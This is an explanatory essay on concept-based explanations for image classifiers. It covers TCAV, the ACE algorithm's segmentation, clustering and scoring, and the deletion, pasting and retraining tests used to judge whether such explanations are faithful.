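# Finding the parts and sub-objects an image classifier relies on, and testing whether such explanations are faithful

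## Concepts, activations and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "police van" or "shovel". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules they end up following, so there is no readable record of why a photograph got its label. Concept-based explanation tries to provide one by describing the network's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are recurring visual elements such as a texture, a part or an object. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of police vans, for which the wheel and the police logo are important concepts. These are called sub-object concepts because they are smaller than the van.

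Explanations of this kind are easy to read whether they are right or wrong, so much of the literature is about testing whether an explanation matches what the network computes.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear step, often replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer computes for one input are the activations at that layer, also called the input's embedding. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A final rescaling turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

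Most concept methods cut the network in two at some chosen layer. Let x be the image, let g stand for everything up to and including that layer, and let h stand for everything after it. The whole classifier f is then

f(x) = h(g(x)).

Here g(x) is a list of p numbers, which we can treat as a point in a p-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie near each other in this space.

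The analyst chooses which layer's activations to examine, and this choice affects which concepts can be found. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations at different depths. These classifiers recognised colours easily at every depth, while their accuracy for objects and people improved towards the later layers.

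### What a heatmap leaves out

Heatmaps, the older and still more common kind of explanation, colour each pixel by its importance for a class score. This importance can be calculated as the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) estimates it without access to the network's internals. It covers the image with many random masks, records the class score for each masked version, and averages the masks with those scores as weights. Pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high are therefore marked as important. In one example, the network finds a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

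The heatmap does not show whether the classifier is responding to the sheep's colour, its outline or the way it stands. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data held few black sheep, which is a reasonable guess, but the heatmap contains no evidence for or against it.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, have a stranger case. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classifies a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A conventional heatmap marks the influential regions, and the reader is left wondering what they have to do with shovels. The concept-based explanation names two things at those locations: "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. So the network apparently took the astronaut's trousers for ski pants. Heatmaps, as Fel and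 colleagues put it, show "where the model looks but not what it sees". (Whether the network really relied on dirt and ski pants is a separate question. People chose those names after looking at groups of image crops.)

A heatmap is also a local explanation, because it explains one prediction on one image. A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model. Kim and colleagues imagine heatmaps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To find out how important ears are for "cat" in general, someone would have to go through the heatmaps one by one, and people may not read them well. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants judged from heatmaps which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

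### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' own proposal starts from a concept that the analyst chooses. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, then runs both through g to get two sets of points in activation space. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector v perpendicular to that boundary and pointing to the striped side.

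The next step is to nudge the activations of a zebra photograph a little way along v and see what happens to the zebra logit. If h_k is the part of h that computes the logit for class k, the rate of change is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v.

For example, in a layer with only two activations, the gradient of the zebra logit at some image might be (3, −1) and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0. Because S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this image.

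S is a local quantity, calculated for a single image. Kim and colleagues derive a global one, the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), which is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and −2.5, four of the five are positive and the TCAV score is 0.8.

The invented numbers average −0.1, so a step towards stripes lowers the zebra logit on average, yet the concept scores 0.8 because the score depends only on the numbers' signs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one could use a measure that takes size into account. This limits how far a TCAV score can be read as concept importance, a number for how much a concept matters, because the score measures how consistently the concept pushes the logit in one direction but does not measure how strongly.

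A second difficulty is that any two sets of photographs, even random ones, will yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. A meaningless direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. At one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" failed this test despite scoring high for zebras.

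The check catches noise but not correlation between a concept and a class. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so repainting a bar did not change its prediction. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class is probably the cause, which seems right. If most of the green examples are also vertical, a boundary between green and red also partly separates vertical from horizontal, so a step across it will change the network's class score.

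### The trouble with labelled concepts

TCAV needs a person to supply the concepts, which is laborious because each concept needs its own set of example images. Ghorbani and colleagues worry more that the possible concepts are unlimited and people may fail to test the right ones. For example, an analyst who tests only "wheel" and "siren" on police vans will not discover that the network relies on the logo.

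*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an explanation can change with the labelled example images used to produce it. The researchers took one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and explained it twice with the same method, first using images from ADE20k and then images from Pascal. In the simplest version of the experiment, they fitted a formula that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in each image, then listed the concepts with the largest weights. For the class "hockey arena", these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a corn field, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

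CAVs also differed between the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed a CAV from each collection for 32 concepts and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was below 0.1, and the value for "rock" was slightly negative. The CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well within their own collections, so poor recognition does not explain the low similarity. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

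Two CAVs for the same concept can differ without either being wrong, because many different boundaries can separate the same two sets of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But the difference does mean that a network has no single "rock direction" for an analyst to find. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, add that CAVs depend on the random images on the other side of the boundary, and on whether a flat boundary can separate the two sets at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in a single setting.

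Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are typically harder to learn from a standard network's features than the scenes they are used to explain. On a measure of accuracy that adjusts for how common each item is, the median concept scored 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Such an explanation suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room, so the objects should be easier to learn than "bathroom". All five were harder to learn, which makes it difficult to see how the network could be using them to identify the room.

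Automatic methods find concepts without labelling and are not limited to a list drawn up in advance. ACE, the algorithm of Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts up the images of a class and groups pieces with similar activations. Later methods find concepts in other ways. The concepts found may still misrepresent how the network works. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses.

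### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but their definition of faithfulness applies unchanged to images. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the problem with plausible but unfaithful explanations using a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model made it.

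Asking people whether an explanation looks right can therefore only measure plausibility, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Comparing explanations with human annotations has the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road, and would score lower for doing so when compared with a box drawn around the car.

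An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights would give them a false account of its reasoning.

It is still worth measuring how well people understand explanations, and this requires human participants. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57% when it used 32. This is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it is not evidence about whether they are faithful.

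Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Answering that requires a measurement, and there are three main families of measurements.

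### Three families of test

A deletion test removes the features an explanation marks as important, most important first, and tracks the class score. Petsiuk and colleagues do this with pixels. If the heatmap of a goldfish is right, the goldfish probability should collapse early, leaving a small area under the curve. In an insertion test, the pixels are added back and the probability should rise early. However, a half-erased photograph is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in training. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch on a plain background may get the label "balloon". *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks (2018)* argues more generally that a falling score may reflect such artefacts and not lost information. Its remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images, which takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the original.

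Surrogate tests don't alter the image. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) define a surrogate as a function s that estimates the model's output f(x) from the explanation E(x) alone. The test measures how far s(E(x)) is from f(x) across many images. They want s to be simple because it stands in for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. However, a surrogate can match the model's outputs without matching its reasoning. In the set of coloured bars, the rule "red means horizontal" would match a perfect orientation detector on 90% of images but be entirely wrong about how the detector works.

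Repainting the bars exposes that rule. Interventions on images apply the same idea by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the outputs. Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept as the average output with the concept present minus the average output with it absent. The edit is trivial for coloured bars, but for photographs they use a generative model, which can only approximate the right edit. Recent methods often just remove the concept. Tokas and Nair (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, locate it in the image and mask it, while *OCCAM* (2026) measures the drop in the predicted class's logit after removal. Interventions of this kind differ little from deletion tests and raise the same worry about off-distribution inputs.

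## ACE: finding parts by segmenting images at three resolutions

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, takes a trained classifier and a set of photographs of one class. It returns groups of image pieces and a TCAV score for each group. For police vans, one group might contain wheels and another patches of asphalt.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried ACE on Inception-V3, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. They picked 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and took 50 training photographs from each. They found that 50 were enough because a class's concepts tend to appear in many of its photographs.

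### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues do not define "concept" precisely. They list three properties that a concept should have:

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept should mean something on its own, and different people should give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails this requirement, while a patch of striped fur can meet it.
- **Coherency.** Examples of one concept should look alike, and should look different from examples of other concepts.
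- **Importance.** The presence of the concept should matter for predicting the class, according to whatever measure of importance the analyst has chosen. (Ghorbani and colleagues call this property saliency.)

Meaningfulness and coherency concern only how plausible the pieces look, so the faithfulness of the explanation depends largely on how importance is measured, which the list doesn't specify. Ghorbani and colleagues offer the list only as a starting point. The NeurIPS reviewers praised the paper's motivation and experiments but thought these requirements "somewhat vague".

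To meet the first two requirements by hand, a person would cut every meaningful piece out of the photographs, group similar pieces and discard the outliers. ACE automates this work in two steps, cutting and grouping, and adds a third that scores the groups.

### Cutting up the photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues chose superpixels over the programs available in 2019 that assign every pixel to a category such as road, sky or person, because the best of those programs need a lot of computation and most cannot segment an image at several levels of detail. Superpixels are quick to compute but cruder, and one may contain nothing meaningful or combine several things.

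Their superpixel algorithm is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). *Relevance maps*, a paper on segmenting brain tumours, explains that SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. The algorithm places centres across the image and assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in these five numbers. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It compares each pixel only with nearby centres, which keeps it fast.

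Ghorbani and colleagues run SLIC three times on every photograph, asking for 15, 50 and 80 segments. Every pixel therefore belongs to three segments of different sizes. An average segment covers about 6.7% of the photograph in the coarsest segmentation, 2% in the middle one and 1.25% in the finest. If the photograph and the segments were square, the segments would be about 26%, 14% and 11% as wide as the photograph.

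The three resolutions are meant to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Small segments tend to contain a single colour or texture, such as asphalt, while larger ones can contain a car window or a face. But segment size is only a rough guide to content. A large segment of clear sky is as plain as a small one, and even the coarsest segmentation will split a van that fills the frame, so "whole objects" must mean objects that are small in the photograph.

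Next, each segment goes through the network on its own. Inception-V3 accepts images of one fixed size, so Ghorbani and colleagues enlarge every segment to that size without preserving its proportions. They also pad it with a grey of value 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. Presumably the grey fills the gaps between an irregular segment and the rectangle around it.

Enlarging the segments allows ACE to recognise the same concept at different sizes. In one example, it grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other, because both filled the frame when they reached the network. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that this works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion.

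It also means that the network receives inputs unlike its training data, since few training photographs show a stretched wheel surrounded by flat grey. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) treats rescaled images as a source of noise for this reason. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) reports a serious case of the problem in networks that detect skin cancer in microscope images. When ACE was applied to them, the networks reacted to the outlines SLIC had cut against the grey, apparently because those outlines resembled a feature of cancer. The resulting concepts looked random, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class.

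Sauter and colleagues solved this by covering random areas of the training images with grey, so that the networks learned to ignore it. This is reasonable when a classifier is still being trained, but it doesn't help explain an existing one, because retraining produces a different network. Ghorbani and colleagues report that resizing worked well in practice for Inception-V3, and the human studies described below support this, but the skin-cancer networks show that it may work less well for other classifiers.

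### Sorting the pieces

ACE treats two segments as similar if their activations are close together. This relies on earlier research, which found that the straight-line distance between activations in the late layers of ImageNet networks agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8" because it seemed the best compromise between earlier layers, which were better at matching colours and textures, and later layers, which were better at matching objects.

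The sorting itself uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centres. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. If z_i is the list of activations for segment i, c(i) is the cluster that segment i belongs to, and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster, then K-means tries to make the total squared distance

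J = Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_c(i)‖²

as small as possible.

Suppose each segment had only one activation, four segments had the values 1, 2, 9 and 10, and K-means started with centres at 1 and 2. It first assigns the value 1 to the first centre and the other three values to the second, which moves to their average, 7. The value 2 is now closer to the first centre, so K-means reassigns it. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the algorithm stops with the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}. With K = 3 it would have split one of these pairs, because K-means returns K clusters however many natural groups there are.

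Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means with K = 25, then cleaned up the clusters. This gave better results than the two algorithms they tried that choose the number of clusters themselves. One of these, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed a second round of clustering to merge them.

The clean-up is necessary because K-means puts every segment somewhere, including the meaningless ones. In each cluster, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre. The totals show how drastic this is. Three cuts give 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per photograph, and 50 photographs give 7,250 segments per class. At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them survive, or about 14%. (These totals are nominal, since SLIC treats the requested number as a starting point. The manual of GRASS GIS, a mapping program with its own version of SLIC, warns that the final number is usually larger.)

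### Which clusters survive

Some clusters are coherent but have little to do with the class. If one police van happens to be parked on a lawn, its photograph may yield dozens of similar pieces of grass. Asphalt, by contrast, appears in almost every photograph of a police van. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore remove clusters whose segments come from only one or a few photographs, and clusters with very few members. They keep a cluster if it meets one of three conditions:

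- its segments come from more than half of the photographs, which means at least 26 of the 50;
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, so at least 13, and it has more than 50 segments;
- it has more than 100 segments.

The paper describes trimming each cluster to 40 segments first and applying these rules second. In that order, the second and third rules could never be met, because they require more than 50 and more than 100 segments. For all three rules to have any effect, ACE must count a cluster's segments before trimming it. This is an inference from the numbers, because the instructions published with the code, *ACE*, do not mention the rules.

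If ACE counts segments before trimming, the filter is lenient. The average cluster then has 7,250 / 25 = 290 segments, almost three times what the third rule requires, so only unusually small clusters would fail. If ACE counted after trimming, the filter would be much stricter, because a cluster would pass only if its 40 segments came from at least 26 photographs.

The third rule also has a gap, because a single photograph that is nearly all grass could supply more than 100 of its 145 segments to one cluster, which would then pass on size alone. The separate ban on clusters from "one or a few number" of photographs presumably prevents this, but Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how many photographs count as a few.

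### Scoring the concepts

Each surviving cluster replaces the example images that a person would otherwise have to collect for TCAV. TCAV then scores the cluster as usual, using a boundary between the cluster's segments and random photographs. The published instructions recommend more than 20 sets of random photographs. ACE discards clusters whose scores do not differ reliably from chance and ranks the rest.

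Ghorbani and colleagues describe the TCAV score as an approximation of a concept's average positive effect. This overstates what the score measures, because the score ignores the size of the effect. Ranking concepts by the score therefore leads to ties. When Sauter and colleagues repeated their TCAV runs 100 times, nearly all the concepts that passed the significance test scored exactly 1.0 in every run.

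In one experiment, the researchers drew a small red square in the corner of every image of cancerous tissue and trained a network to tell cancerous from healthy tissue. The network classified every test image correctly, as expected with such an easy clue. ACE returned the red square as a concept with a score of 1.0. This is better evidence for ACE than most examples in this literature, because the researchers had planted the clue and knew what ACE should find. However, three other concepts also scored 1.0, so the ranking did not single out the square. Ties may be less common in a network with 1,000 classes than in one with two, but nothing in the definition of the score prevents them.

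The grey padding may also affect the scores. The concept's examples are segments padded with grey, while the random examples, according to the published instructions, should be ordinary photographs. A boundary between the two sets could partly separate padded images from unpadded ones, and the CAV would then point partly towards "grey". Repeating the test with new random photographs would not fix this, because only the concept's examples would be padded each time.

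Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE could use any other measure of concept importance in place of TCAV, and the clusters would stay the same.

### What people made of the concepts

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the image that did not belong in each set of six. Fifteen of the questions used concepts from ACE, and another fifteen used concepts from an existing hand-labelled collection. Participants chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15).

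The scores show that ACE's groups are about as easy to tell apart as groups made by people. The two-point difference is not a reason to prefer ACE's concepts, since it amounts to a third of a question per person and both scores are close to the maximum. The trimming must help ACE, because the 40 segments nearest a centre are the most alike in the cluster. The test does not cover the segments ACE discarded.

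A second study, again with 30 people, tested whether the concepts were meaningful. Each of the fifteen scored questions showed two sets of four segments, one from a single concept and the other chosen at random from images of the same class. Participants picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. This is a weak test, however, because almost any successful clustering would look more orderly than random segments.

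As a harder test, the participants then described their chosen set in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption in the paper gives 55%), and 77% used one of the two most common words. Ghorbani and colleagues read this as evidence of consistent meanings. The agreement is fairly good for a free choice of words, but it can leave unclear which part a set of segments shows. For one set in the paper, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference between a face and a whole person matters a great deal if the purpose is to find the parts a classifier relies on.

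Even if people agreed on a name for a concept, the name could be wrong. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, point out that the way a method presents an unusual feature can lead people to believe, wrongly, that they understand the model's reasoning. Sauter and colleagues created such a situation by training a network to tell melanoma from other skin tumours on two collections of images that differed in how laboratories had stained and scanned the tissue. The network reached 100% accuracy, and could have done so from the staining and scanning alone. ACE returned one significant concept, but the problem was not obvious from looking at its pieces. The researchers confirmed the problem by finding that all the pieces came from the same collection.

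### Police vans, basketball and carousels

Many of the results for Inception-V3 match what a person would expect. The word "Police" on the side of a van scored highly, as did the tyres, while asphalt scored low. Asphalt is common enough in these photographs to form its own cluster and pass the frequency rules, but its low ACE score indicates that it matters little. A method that ranked concepts by frequency could not make this distinction.

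For basketball, more surprisingly, the highest-scoring concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so the network could easily have learned to associate jerseys with basketball.

Counting jerseys shows that they are correlated with the basketball class in the training data, but not that the network uses them to recognise it. TCAV can give a high score to a correlated concept that the network ignores, as it did with the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues. The network may well rely on jerseys, but someone would have to change or remove them to find out. Ghorbani and colleagues did run removal experiments with ACE's concepts, but they report the results for all 100 classes together and not for jerseys in particular.

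ACE divided images of carousels into lights, poles and seats, and scored each part separately. The lights scored higher than the seats. Sub-object concepts are most useful in cases like this, where a person would have little idea which of several plausible parts the classifier relies on most.

### Where ACE goes wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns concepts that make no sense to people, possibly because of poor segmentation, poor clustering or a difference between what the network treats as similar and what people see as similar. They report that such concepts were rare and never among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. However, this is only weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on them. A jumbled cluster tends to yield an unstable CAV, so TCAV will probably give it a low score whether or not it contains something the network uses.

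Other settings and classes can give messier results. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used ACE to extract 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes with the network GoogLeNet. For the class "tiger cat", many of the concepts looked like random patches, and most had a negative influence on the prediction. The most negative concept showed tiger stripes. Some photographs labelled "tiger cat" turned out to show tigers, so ACE helped expose labelling errors even though much of its output was unreadable.

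Duplicate concepts are another problem. In one class, ACE found three kinds of sea surface (wavy, calm and shiny) and gave them similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues do not know whether the network represents them differently or whether they should be a single "ocean" concept. The separate clusters do not answer this, because k-means with a smaller K might have merged them. Duplicates also distort a short list of top concepts, since the three sea surfaces take up three places. Sauter and colleagues also found duplicates in their skin images.

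Much therefore depends on choices the analyst makes by hand, and later users have chosen differently. Huang and colleagues kept the three resolutions but used 10 clusters and took activations from an earlier layer, "mixed4c". *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence*, which adapts ACE to tissue samples, uses 15 clusters and layer 42 of 50. Sauter and colleagues found the number of clusters by trial and error. They also had to avoid the convolutional layers, which preserve spatial information, because ACE was grouping pieces by position rather than content. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. That seems sensible, but it would make classes harder to compare.

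Whatever its settings, ACE can only find concepts that occupy a connected patch of pixels, so it will miss an abstract property such as symmetry or the arrangement of several parts. It also shows each piece cropped from its surroundings, so a reader cannot see where in the image the piece was. Sauter and colleagues therefore left out one planned experiment in which the clue would have been the position of the tissue in the image.

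Another limitation is that SLIC sets segment boundaries by colour and position, without using the network. A white van against a pale sky may share a segment with the sky, while a two-colour logo may be split in two. K-means then assigns each segment to exactly one cluster. If a segment contains the bottom of a wheel and the road beneath it, ACE must assign it to either "wheel" or "asphalt", although the network may be responding to both. Matrix factorization, which several later methods use instead of clustering, avoids this choice by describing each piece as a mixture of concepts in different amounts.

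## Testing ACE: removing, adding and pasting together concepts

For basketball photographs, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as more important than the ball. If that ranking is right, hiding the jerseys should reduce the network's accuracy more than hiding the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's rankings across all 100 classes by removing concepts from photographs, adding them back step by step, and pasting them together on a blank background.

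### Sufficient and destroying sets of concepts

The tests build on two measures that Dabkowski and Gal defined for pixels in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents that classification. In their example, the classifier was over 90% confident of "seal" when shown only a few fragments of the animal, including parts of its whiskered face, although a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for a seal.

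Ghorbani and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts. The smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) are the smallest set of concepts enough to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts (SDC) are the smallest set whose removal causes a wrong prediction.

The two sets can differ in size. Suppose a network predicts "police van" whenever it detects either a police logo or a siren. One concept is then sufficient, but destroying the prediction requires removing both. If the network required both concepts, the sufficient set would contain two, and removing either one would destroy the prediction.

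Finding the smallest set exactly would take a long search, because 25 concepts have more than 33 million possible combinations. Ghorbani and colleagues instead add or remove concepts in order of their TCAV scores and record the accuracy after each change. This gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest set, since another combination might have the same effect with fewer concepts.

### Removing and adding

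For this experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not train on. The images came from the same 100 classes, about ten per class. The researchers cut each image into segments at several resolutions, as ACE does, and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples had the most similar activations.

With only the five most important concepts visible, the network came "within 80% of the original accuracy". The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means accuracy reached 80% of its original level. A network that was right on 75% of whole photographs would be right on about 60% of the partial ones. Removing the same five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

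Five concepts may cover a large part of a photograph. Suppose a class has 25 equally common concepts, each pixel lies in three overlapping segments with independently assigned concepts, and a pixel is blanked if any of its segments belongs to a removed concept. Each segment has a one-in-five chance of belonging to the top five concepts, so a pixel remains with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, and removing those concepts would blank about half the photograph. Overlapping segments often show the same thing, which would reduce the blanked area, but important concepts may be unusually common, which would increase it. Ghorbani and colleagues do not report this area, so it is hard to judge how impressive the two results are.

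As controls, they also added and removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. These controls are important because deletion tests have problems unrelated to ACE.

### Pasting concepts onto a blank image

When concepts are added back to a photograph, each piece appears in its original place, so the network still gets some information about how the parts are arranged. To test whether the pieces alone are enough for the network to recognize the class, Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. They made 100 such images per class.

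For 20 classes, including zebra and liner, Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the pasted images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly. These results are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The paper gives that rate as 0.001%, probably because of a percent sign mistakenly added to the fraction 0.001.

A zebra made of scattered patches has no legs, head or outline, so the network can evidently recognise these 20 classes without the parts in their usual arrangement. Jerseys, lionfish patterns and king snake patterns worked the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers do surprisingly well from small local patches and favour texture over shape.

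The test is better evidence about arrangement than about texture. Zebra skin is a texture, but a segment can also contain a face or a small object, and pasting preserves the shape of these. A network that can recognise a zebra from its skin may also still use the zebra's shape in an ordinary photograph, where both are available. For nearly half of the classes, the network got at most 40% of the pasted images right, perhaps because arrangement matters for those classes or because four concepts leave out something important.

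It would have helped to paste together four low-ranking concepts as a comparison. Ghorbani and colleagues do not report doing this, so the test supports the concepts more than their ranking. A comparison with pieces of unseen photographs would also have helped, because the pieces came from training photographs and the network might do less well with unfamiliar ones.

Still, I would give this test more weight than the removal test.

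 A strange image can easily cause a wrong answer, but it will rarely produce the one right answer out of 1,000 by accident.

### What to put in the hole

Removing a segment from an image means replacing its pixels with something else. Ghorbani and colleagues do not say what they used. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, describe ACE as replacing the pixels with zeros, which for Inception-V3 would be the same grey that ACE uses for padding.

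They object that nobody knows how to delete one concept completely while leaving the others alone. A grey patch over a van's wheel hides the tyre, but its round outline may still suggest a wheel, and it may also hide some of the road. A more accurate approach would average the network's output over everything that could plausibly have been in the hole, but this requires far too much computation. (Some later methods paint in a plausible background or mask the hole inside the network.)

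Kumar and colleagues tested how much the choice matters with ResNet-50, another common image classifier, which they had adapted to a collection of 101 object categories. They found 12 concepts for the class "face". For a single photograph, they deleted these concepts one by one from the activations of a late layer and tracked the probability of "face", whereas Ghorbani and colleagues altered the image itself.

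For concepts from K-means, they compared three ways of deleting a cluster:

- setting its activations to zero;
- replacing them with the average activations for the class;
- replacing them with the average of whatever activations remained.

The order of deletion was the same each time. The curves started and ended at about the same probabilities but differed in between, most from the fourth deletion to the ninth. The probability fell fastest with zeros, which would suggest a fairly faithful explanation, and more slowly with either average, which would suggest the opposite.

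Kumar and colleagues also tested two methods that describe activations as a sum of components: NMF, which allows only non-negative components, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. With either method, one can delete a concept by rebuilding the activations without its component. But NMF components can overlap, so the rebuilt activations may still point partly in the deleted direction. The researchers therefore also tried removing everything in that direction, which deletes the concept fully but can damage concepts that overlap with it. The two procedures gave very different scores for both NMF and PCA.

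This photograph shows that the filling can reverse the test's result, though one example cannot show how often this happens. Deletion scores might still rank explanation methods correctly if everyone used the same filling, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a measure of faithfulness should be able to judge one method by itself, and that someone could design a method to do well with a particular filling.

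### Images unlike any in training

Kumar and colleagues also object that deletion produces off-distribution inputs. They deleted ten concepts in turn from an intermediate layer and used a program that detects unusual activations to check the whole test set. With K-means and NMF, the program flagged a considerably larger share of images as they deleted more concepts. For NMF, most of the rise came after the seventh deletion, so the early part of a deletion curve may be more trustworthy than the rest.

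With PCA, the detector flagged nothing. Rebuilding the activations with PCA adds the average activations back in, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the procedure may not delete the concepts. The detector also classified all-zero activations as normal, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* shows how much unfamiliar images can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen any like them.

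ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important in both the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If accuracy drops sharply, the heatmap probably marked informative pixels.

A small artificial problem shows why retraining matters. The data had 16 features, only four of them informative, and the researchers ranked them in the worst possible order, with the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features, leaving only the four informative ones.

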